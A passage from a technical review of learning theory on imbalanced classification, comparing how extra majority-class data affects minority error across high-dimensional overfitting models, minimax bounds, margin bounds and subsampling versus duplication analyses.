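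The sizes of the errors are another reason to doubt that extreme points explain the benchmark results. With only a few features, a boundary that classifies all m minority training examples correctly should misclassify only around one in m new ones, or about 2% for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.07% for the 1,387 blond men. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' test with four features, the worst-group errors were 34% and 60%. Their plot of the main Waterbirds feature showed tails unlike a uniform distribution's, which is consistent with the theory but leaves most of the error unexplained. Either the training examples were not separable in those four features, or the network represented new photographs differently from its training photographs.

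### Training scores in high dimensions

When data have many dimensions, a linear classifier can fit every minority training example and still misclassify a large share of new ones. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) derive exact formulas for this case in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*. They keep the two normally distributed classes, centred at μ and −μ with variance 1 in every direction, but let the number of dimensions d grow in proportion to the number of training examples n.

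The classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w has length 1, and answers "minority" when the score is positive. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between w and the ideal direction μ. If the sign is flipped for majority examples, so that a positive score always means a correct answer, new examples score

minority: ρ‖μ‖ + b + G  majority: ρ‖μ‖ − b + G

where G is a standard normal random number. Imbalance makes b negative, which brings minority scores closer to zero. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the minority error is Φ(−ρ‖μ‖ − b) and the majority error is Φ(−ρ‖μ‖ + b).

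Training scores follow the same distributions, except that any score that would have fallen below the margin κ is raised to exactly κ. Training accuracy is therefore perfect, and the training scores don't show the part of the distribution where new examples are misclassified. In the low-dimensional theory, only a few extreme points lie on the margin, but here a large fraction of the data does. One of Lyu and colleagues' simulations has 10,000 examples in 4,000 dimensions, with 15% in the minority and ‖μ‖ = 1.75. Solving their equations for this case puts about 61% of the minority training examples and 18% of the majority ones on the margin. The error rates on new examples are about 25% for the minority and 3% for the majority.

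Overfitting affects the minority class more because the two classes share what Lyu and colleagues call an "overfitting budget": the squared lift, averaged over all training examples, cannot exceed (1 − ρ²)·d/n. A small class contributes little to that average, so the classifier can lift each of its examples a long way without exceeding this limit. Their equations imply that the total lift is equal in the two classes. With ten majority examples for every minority example, the average minority example is therefore lifted ten times as far as the average majority example, and its training score is correspondingly more misleading.

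### What happens when only the majority grows

Lyu and colleagues prove that the minority error rises as the minority's share of a fixed total falls. In their simulations, with 100 examples in 200 dimensions, the error approaches 100%. Because the total is fixed, the minority also loses examples as its share falls, but the same formulas can describe a minority of constant size. The table gives the formulas' solutions for 100 minority examples in 500 dimensions, with ‖μ‖ = 2. These figures are approximate because the formulas are exact only in the limit of large samples.

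| Majority examples | Minority error | Majority error | Both errors after moving the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 300 | 17.7% | 2.8% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 27.8% | 1.0% | 7.2% |
| 3,000 | 36.8% | 0.4% | 6.9% |

In this model, unlike in the low-dimensional theory, the errors are large enough to matter in practice. Increasing the majority from 100 to 1,000 examples more than quadruples the minority's error under ordinary training, and subsampling back to 100 lowers it to 8.8%. Keeping all the data and moving the threshold lowers it further, because the extra examples improve the classifier's direction (ρ rises from 0.68 to 0.73) and do harm only through b.

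Lyu and colleagues study a remedy called margin rebalancing, which requires minority examples to have τ times the margin of majority ones. They prove that this leaves the direction w unchanged and only adds κ(τ − 1)/(τ + 1) to b, where κ is the margin without rebalancing. It is thus equivalent to moving the threshold after training. (The result is for classes. In Sagawa and colleagues' theory, a larger margin for minority groups can also change how much the model relies on a spurious feature.)

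The best τ makes the two error rates equal, and for a small minority it grows roughly as one over the square root of the minority's share. Cao and colleagues' margins for rare classes grow more slowly, as one over the fourth root. With 1,000 majority examples in the table, the best τ is about 4.4, and with 3,000 it is in the hundreds. With more than 3,000, no positive τ moves the threshold far enough, so setting the threshold directly is simpler.

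*When Resampling/reweighting Improves Feature Learning in Imbalanced Classification?* also studies a high-dimensional toy model, using a non-rigorous method from statistical physics. It finds a case in which feature learning works best without resampling or reweighting, whatever the loss or classifier. This fits the benchmark results in which delayed reweighting did better than balancing from the start.

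### Extreme imbalance

Lyu and colleagues also analyse the case where the minority's share shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. The outcome then depends on the number of dimensions per minority example, d/m.

If d/m is much smaller than ‖μ‖², both error rates approach zero without rebalancing. If d/m is much larger than ‖μ‖² but much smaller than ‖μ‖⁴, an ordinary maximum-margin classifier gets almost every new minority example wrong, while one with a suitable τ gets almost everything right. Once d/m is much larger than ‖μ‖⁴, no choice of τ does better than guessing.

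The size of the majority appears in none of these conditions. When imbalance is extreme, adding majority examples cannot make a minority learnable if it is too small, or cause failure on one that is well separated. The upper limit has the same form as Kou and colleagues' threshold for harmful overfitting, with the number of minority examples in place of the total. Training on a balanced subset should therefore also succeed in the middle range, although Lyu and colleagues do not analyse subsampling.

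### Tests on real features

Lyu and colleagues tested this on real data by training linear classifiers on three imbalanced datasets: gene activity in single blood cells, CIFAR-10 pictures of deer and dogs, and film reviews. A pre-trained network supplied the features for the pictures and reviews. In all three datasets, normal curves cut off at the margin fitted the training scores, and the minority class's curve was cut off more. Later slides by Lyu and colleagues show a similar pattern in the internal activations of a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on true and false answers to questions.

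In their simulations, imbalance also made the classifier's predicted probabilities less reliable, even with the best τ. With 1,000 examples in 500 dimensions, the mean squared gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.001 when the classes were equal in size and 0.18 when the minority class made up 5% of the examples. Part of this gap is by design, because a classifier that treats the classes equally overestimates the probability of the rare class if that class is also rare in new data.

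The results on real datasets support the account of how training scores are distorted, but Lyu and colleagues did not hold the minority fixed and enlarge the majority in any of those datasets. They also used networks that were already trained. The CIFAR-10 network had been trained on the full, balanced training set, so that test does not show how imbalance affects the features themselves.

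## How class sizes enter bounds on test loss

Many theorems about imbalanced data give upper or lower bounds on the test loss, not its exact value. The kind of bound determines whether a theorem shows that extra majority data does harm.

### What each kind of bound can show

Proving that a larger majority class increases error requires a lower bound on the error with a large majority that exceeds the upper bound with a small majority, for the same method and classes. A rising upper bound, like the one in Xu and Chen's theorem, is not enough, because the error may not rise with it. The error can also rise towards an upper bound that stays constant, so a constant bound does not rule out harm.

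A minimax rate describes the lowest worst-case error that any method can achieve over a family of data distributions. Adding majority examples can't raise this error, because a method can always discard them. A minimax rate can therefore support the claim that extra majority data doesn't help, but not the claim that it does harm.

### Imbalanced classes and the cube root of the minority

In the theorems of Chatterji and colleagues, each input is a single number x between 0 and 1. Each class has a probability density over these numbers, which differs by at most |x − x′| between any two points x and x′. The training set contains n_maj majority and n_min minority examples, but half of the test examples come from each class. The excess risk is a method's expected test error minus that of the best possible classifier, which knows both densities. For imbalanced classes, they prove that

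minimax excess risk ≥ 1 / (600 · n_min^(1/3))

The size of the majority class does not appear in the bound. With unlimited majority data, a learner would know the majority's density exactly but would still be unsure where the minority's density was higher or lower.

The cube root comes from small bumps in the minority's density. Suppose the majority is spread evenly over the interval, divided into K equal bins. In each bin, the minority's density is slightly above the majority's in one half and slightly below it in the other, and the learner has to determine which half is higher. The limit on the slope keeps the bumps below a height of 1/(4K), so a wrong guess in one bin adds an amount proportional to 1/K² to the test loss. Wrong guesses in a fixed fraction of the K bins therefore add about 1/K in total.

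Each minority example provides at most 1/(3K³) units of information about a given bin. If K is about n_min^(1/3), all n_min minority examples together provide too little information to determine the bumps in most bins, and the excess risk is about n_min^(−1/3). Majority examples provide no information about the bumps. Halving the worst-case excess risk therefore takes eight times as many minority examples.

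A simple method achieves this rate by subsampling the majority to n_min examples, dividing the interval into about n_min^(1/3) bins, and predicting the more common label in each bin. With 100 minority examples, this gives about five bins averaging 40 examples each. Chatterji and colleagues prove that the method's excess risk is at most a constant times n_min^(−1/3), so no other method can improve on its worst case by more than a constant factor.

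A vote that uses all the data but gives both classes equal total weight should reach the same rate, so subsampling is not the only good choice.

Extra majority data doesn't help the best method in this setting, and it can make an unweighted vote on all the data fail badly. Densities with such gentle slopes always lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so the minority's density is never more than three times the majority's. Once majority examples outnumber minority ones by more than three to one, and each bin has enough examples, the unweighted vote predicts the majority class in every bin and misclassifies the entire minority class.

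The gentle slopes also make the classes so similar that even the best classifier is wrong at least 37.5% of the time, so the task is much harder than telling blond hair from dark. Steeper densities would presumably change the constants but not the cube root. Because of the constant 1/600, the lower bound is only 0.036 percentage points for 100 minority examples. The theorem is therefore useful for describing how the error scales with the minority's size, but not for estimating how large the error is.

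Chatterji and colleagues leave open the possibility that a method using more information about the classes could do better. In the toy example of two Gaussian classes, extra majority data helps if the classes are known to have the same shape.

A lower bound far below the true error can be misleading, because the two need not follow the same trend. Chatterji and colleagues apply an older bound from research on cost-sensitive classification, in which the two kinds of mistake are weighted differently. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/(nρ), where n is the total number of examples and ρ is the ratio of majority to minority examples. With n fixed, it therefore falls as the imbalance grows, as if imbalance made the problem easier.

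### Imbalanced groups and the value of overlap

Majority data can be more useful when the imbalance is between groups. In the second setting that Chatterji and colleagues study, the groups have different inputs, but the same input has the same label probabilities in both. The overlap τ measures how similar the groups' inputs are. It is one minus the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups assign to any set of inputs, so it is 0 when they share no inputs and 1 when their distributions are identical. The bound is

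minimax excess risk ≥ 1 / (200 · [(2 − τ) · n_min + τ · n_maj]^(1/3))

The expression in square brackets acts as an effective sample size. It equals 200 when both groups have 100 examples, whatever the overlap, and each further majority example adds τ to it. In the table, the minority stays at 100 examples while the majority grows from 100 to 10,000.

| Overlap τ | Effective sample size, 100 majority examples | Effective sample size, 10,000 majority examples | Lower bound on excess risk, 100 majority examples | Lower bound on excess risk, 10,000 majority examples |
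|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 0.085% | 0.085% |
| 0.1 | 200 | 1,190 | 0.085% | 0.047% |
| 1 | 200 | 10,100 | 0.085% | 0.023% |

With no overlap, the 9,900 extra majority examples are useless in the worst case. With an overlap of 0.1, they count as 990 examples, and the lower bound falls by 45%. With complete overlap, they are as useful as minority examples.

A falling lower bound means that lower loss may be possible, but Chatterji and colleagues do not give a method that reaches the bound at intermediate overlaps. Their upper bound for subsampling is a constant times n_min^(−1/3) at every overlap, so their proof that subsampling is optimal applies only when τ is small compared with n_min/n_maj, which is 0.01 here. With complete overlap, subsampling discards 98% of the useful data.

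They consider it unrealistic to expect enough overlap in practice for majority data to help. On Waterbirds, hardly any majority picture looks like a waterbird on land, so τ should be close to zero. But the network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained without any minority pictures still learned to recognise birds on a grey background. The theorem assumes only that similar inputs have similar label probabilities, so in the worst case nothing learned about one region of inputs applies to another. Real networks can reuse features across regions, so the theorem understates how much majority data can help.

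In both settings, extra majority data does not raise the lowest test loss that a method can achieve. When the extra data does harm, as in several of the experiments and models above, the cause must be how a particular method uses it. The flat accuracy in the cat and dog experiment is consistent with this, since the losses used there were designed for imbalance.

### Margin bounds for a single class

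The upper bounds of Cao and colleagues lead to practical advice on margins. They define a training example's margin as the score of its true class minus the highest score of any other class. The class margin γ_j is the smallest margin among the n_j training examples of class j. If the network fits all the training data, then with high probability its error on new examples of class j is, up to a constant factor, at most

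(1/γ_j) · √(C/n_j) + log(n)/√n_j

Here C measures the complexity of the functions the network can represent. The proof applies a standard bound to the examples of class j alone, so the sizes of the other classes don't enter the bound directly. The total n appears only because the theorem requires higher confidence for larger datasets.

A larger majority can still raise this bound by reducing γ_j. In the earlier example of two normal classes centred at −4 and 4, the maximum-margin boundary lies about 1.67 from the nearest point of each class when both have 100 examples. If the majority grows to 10,000 examples while the minority stays at 100, the distance falls to about 0.98. This increases the main term of the minority's bound by a factor of about 1.7.

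For two classes, shifting the boundary gives one class more margin at the other's expense and keeps the total, β, the same. Cao and colleagues choose the split that minimises the sum of the two classes' main terms. The margin for class 1 is then

γ₁ = β · n₂^(1/4) / (n₁^(1/4) + n₂^(1/4))

Each class's margin is therefore proportional to one over the fourth root of its size, and the paper's loss uses this rule. With 100 minority and 10,000 majority examples, the minority gets 76% of the total margin. If C is 1, the sum is 0.17/β with these margins, compared with 0.22/β with equal margins.

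Subsampling to 100 examples per class gives 0.4/β′, where β′ is the new total margin. By this measure, subsampling is better only if discarding the 9,900 majority examples makes the total margin at least 2.3 times as large. In the example with normal classes, the total margin becomes only 1.7 times as large, so the bound is lower when we keep all the data and shift the boundary.

Cao and colleagues warn that their bound may not be tight, and that a sharper one could lead to a cube root instead of a fourth root. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, extend the bound to many classes by replacing the error with the chance that an example's loss exceeds a threshold. They also arrive at a fourth root, and use it to correct each class's score during training by a quarter of log(n_j).

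In their experiments, the full log(n_j) worked best. At a class ratio of 100 to 1, it gives the majority a handicap of 4.6, compared with 1.15 from the margin bound, so the bound gives the right direction for the correction but underestimates its size. The stronger correction matches the logit adjustment of Menon and colleagues, which is derived from class frequencies without a margin bound.

#### Two bounds that move in opposite directions

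*A Unified Generalization Analysis of Re-Weighting and Logit-Adjustment for Imbalanced Learning* (2023) criticises class-by-class bounds for treating different losses too much alike, and for failing to explain why delayed reweighting works. It bounds the average of the class losses directly. Apart from a term for the training loss and the confidence level, the bound for k classes is

(complexity / (k · π_min)) · Σ_y μ_y √π_y

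where π_y is the share of class y, π_min is the smallest class's share, and μ_y measures how sharply the loss on class y responds to changes in the scores. The division by π_min is needed because a low average error can hide a high error on a small class.

According to the paper, upweighting the minority from the start of training makes the majority harder to fit, which loosens the bound. Delayed reweighting avoids this by starting with an unweighted loss.

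Suppose every μ_y is 1 and the complexity of n examples is 1/√n. With two classes of 100 examples each, the new bound's complexity term is 0.1, and so is the corresponding term in the class-by-class bound. When the majority grows to 10,000, the new one rises to 0.55 while the class-by-class one falls to 0.055. Both are valid upper bounds on the same loss, so the rise in one of them cannot be evidence of harm. (The new bound can be the tighter one for losses that respond much less sharply on large classes.)

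Luo, Hong and colleagues (2025) also build on these bounds in *Long-tailed Recognition with Model Rebalancing*. They reserve a small set of a network's parameters for the rare classes and report better accuracy on them. Their theorem states that any such network has a lower balanced loss, up to a constant, than any network without the reserved parameters. This can't be literally true, because the first network could be badly trained and the second well trained. The theorem is better read as a comparison of upper bounds, which does not establish which loss is lower.

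### Subsampling and duplication as transfer learning

Bounds can also be used to compare subsampling with methods that keep all the data. Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, treat imbalance as a mismatch between training data, where class sizes differ, and test data, where they are equal. They bound how far the test loss can exceed its lowest possible value when training picks the function with the lowest average training loss. They assume that the loss never exceeds some value b, and that the function with the lowest possible test loss is among the candidates.

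Their bounds use the Rademacher complexity R_n, which measures how well the candidate functions can fit pure noise in n examples. For a smooth model with p parameters, it is about √(p/n). After subsampling to equal classes, the excess loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

4 · R_(2·n_min) + (4√(2 log(1/δ)) + 12) · b/√(2·n_min)

If we instead duplicate random minority examples until the classes are equal, the excess loss is, up to a constant factor and smaller terms, at most

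R_(2·n_maj) + (1 + √(n_min · log(2·n_min) / (n_maj − n_min)))² · R_(n_min)

where the last complexity is for the minority class alone.

With 100 minority and 10,000 majority examples, the leading complexity term, ignoring constants, is √(p/200) for subsampling and √(p/20,000) for duplication. The subsampling term is ten times as large because subsampling discards 9,900 majority examples. But the bound for duplication has a second term because copies add no new information about the minority. That term is about 0.15√p, which is larger than the subsampling term of about 0.07√p. We can't firmly rank the two methods from these figures because the constants are unstated, and Xia and Klusowski conclude that the two guarantees match up to logarithmic factors.

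They recommend subsampling when computing power is scarce and duplication when data is scarce. The bounds do not establish the advice about scarce data, though it is plausible. When only the majority class grows, the bound for subsampling stays the same and the bound for duplication falls towards a level set by the minority class.

The result for subsampling also covers keeping K majority examples, where K can exceed n_min, but it then adds the term 12b · |K/(K + n_min) − 1/2|. With 100 minority examples and K = 150, this term is 1.2b, which already exceeds the largest possible loss. The bound is therefore uninformative about ordinary training, or about discarding only some of the excess majority examples.

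Xia and Klusowski also analyse correcting the predicted probabilities after training, which amounts to logit adjustment. For models with a fixed number of parameters, the correction's error bound is of order 1/√(π · n_min), where π is the minority's share, compared with 1/√n_min for duplication. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the correction's bound is about ten times larger, and it increases further as the majority grows. Its actual error may be much lower than the bound. In the high-dimensional model of Lyu and colleagues, moving the threshold gave lower minority error than subsampling at every unequal ratio in the earlier table.

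The results are less favourable for SMOTE, a popular method that creates artificial minority examples on the lines between neighbouring real ones. In d dimensions, its bound has an additional term of order n_min^(−1/d). With 100 minority examples in ten dimensions, n_min^(−1/d) is 0.63, compared with 0.1 for n_min^(−1/2). In simulations where the majority class made up 90% of the examples, SMOTE had a higher excess loss than duplication in nearly every case.

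These guarantees are useful only if the complexity shrinks as the sample grows. It may not shrink for a network large enough to fit any labels. The bounds are therefore useful for overparameterised networks only when something, such as a penalty on the weights, limits the functions that training can produce.

### When a larger minority share does not help

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How does promoting the minority fraction affect generalization?*, find that raising a minority group's share of the data can lower accuracy on that group. In their model, each group's inputs follow a normal distribution with its own mean and covariance. A fixed network with one hidden layer supplies the label probabilities for every group. A second network of the same shape learns from n examples by ordinary training, starting from a specially calculated point close to the first network's weights.

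No feature is misleading in this model, and examples from any group can help to recover the weights. The bound on each group's loss shrinks as √(d · log(n)/n), where d is the number of input dimensions, multiplied by a factor that depends on the group's share λ. If all the groups' means are equally far from zero, this factor is of order

1/(1 + √λ) for the group with the smallest covariance

1 + √λ for the group with the largest covariance

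Increasing a group's share of the training data lowers the bound if the group's inputs vary little and raises it if they vary a lot. Extreme inputs push neurons into the flat parts of their activation function, where the output hardly depends on the weights, so these examples are less informative.

As printed, the theorem bounds the loss itself. But because the labels are random, no network's loss can approach zero, so the bound presumably applies to the excess above the lowest possible loss.

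Both trends assume a fixed total, so a larger minority share also means fewer majority examples. If the minority instead stays at 100 examples while the majority grows from 100 to 10,000, the same formula gives a tighter bound for both kinds of minority, assuming the unstated constants are 1. The factor √(log(n)/n) falls to less than a fifth of its original value. For a minority with the smallest covariance, the other factor rises to about 1.6 times its original value, but the bound still falls by more than two thirds. For a minority with the largest covariance, both factors fall.

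Li and colleagues varied the minority group's share of a synthetic dataset with two groups. When the majority's variance was ten times the minority's, raising the minority's share from zero to half lowered the minority's loss. When they swapped the variances, raising the share from zero to 30% increased the minority's loss.

Li and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair using 5,000 photographs from CelebA. Accuracy fell when they raised the share of men while men were the minority, but improved when they raised the share of women while women were the minority. They connect this with the larger covariance of the men's features, but the two covariances differ by only about 4% in size.

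A simpler explanation may be that there were fewer examples of the minority class, blond people. Blond hair is much rarer among the men in CelebA than among the women, so with random selection, raising the men's share from 20% to 50% would cut the number of blond examples from about 990 to 660.

### The bounds side by side

The table also includes Xu and Chen's bound for atypical examples, which has the ratio of class sizes in an exponent. The last column describes the bound, and the error may change differently. In the table, n is the total number of examples.

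| Source and setting | How the sizes enter | Kind of bound | When only the majority grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues, imbalanced classes | n_min^(−1/3) | Minimax lower bound, which a subsampling method matches up to a constant | Stays the same |
| Chatterji and colleagues, imbalanced groups with overlap τ | [(2 − τ) · n_min + τ · n_maj]^(−1/3) | Minimax lower bound | Stays the same if τ is 0; otherwise falls |
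| Cao and colleagues, error on one class | 1/(γ_j · √n_j), with the class's own size and margin | Upper bound | Rises for the minority only if its margin shrinks |
| Ren and colleagues, average over many classes | Average of 1/(γ_j · √n_j) over the classes | Upper bound | Falls if the margins stay the same |
| *A Unified Generalization Analysis of Re-Weighting and Logit-Adjustment for Imbalanced Learning*, average over classes | Roughly √n/n_min, if the loss responds equally sharply on every class | Upper bound | Rises |
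| Xia and Klusowski, subsampling to equal classes | 1/√n_min | Upper bound | Stays the same |
| Xia and Klusowski, duplicating minority examples | 1/√n_maj plus a multiple of 1/√n_min | Upper bound | Falls towards a level set by the minority |
| Xia and Klusowski, correcting the probabilities after training | √n/n_min | Upper bound | Rises |
| Li and colleagues, groups that share one labelling rule | √(log(n)/n) times a factor that depends on the group's share | Upper bound | Falls |
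| Xu and Chen, atypical minority examples in a two-layer network | exp(−constant · n_min/n_maj) | Upper bound | Rises, until its conditions fail |
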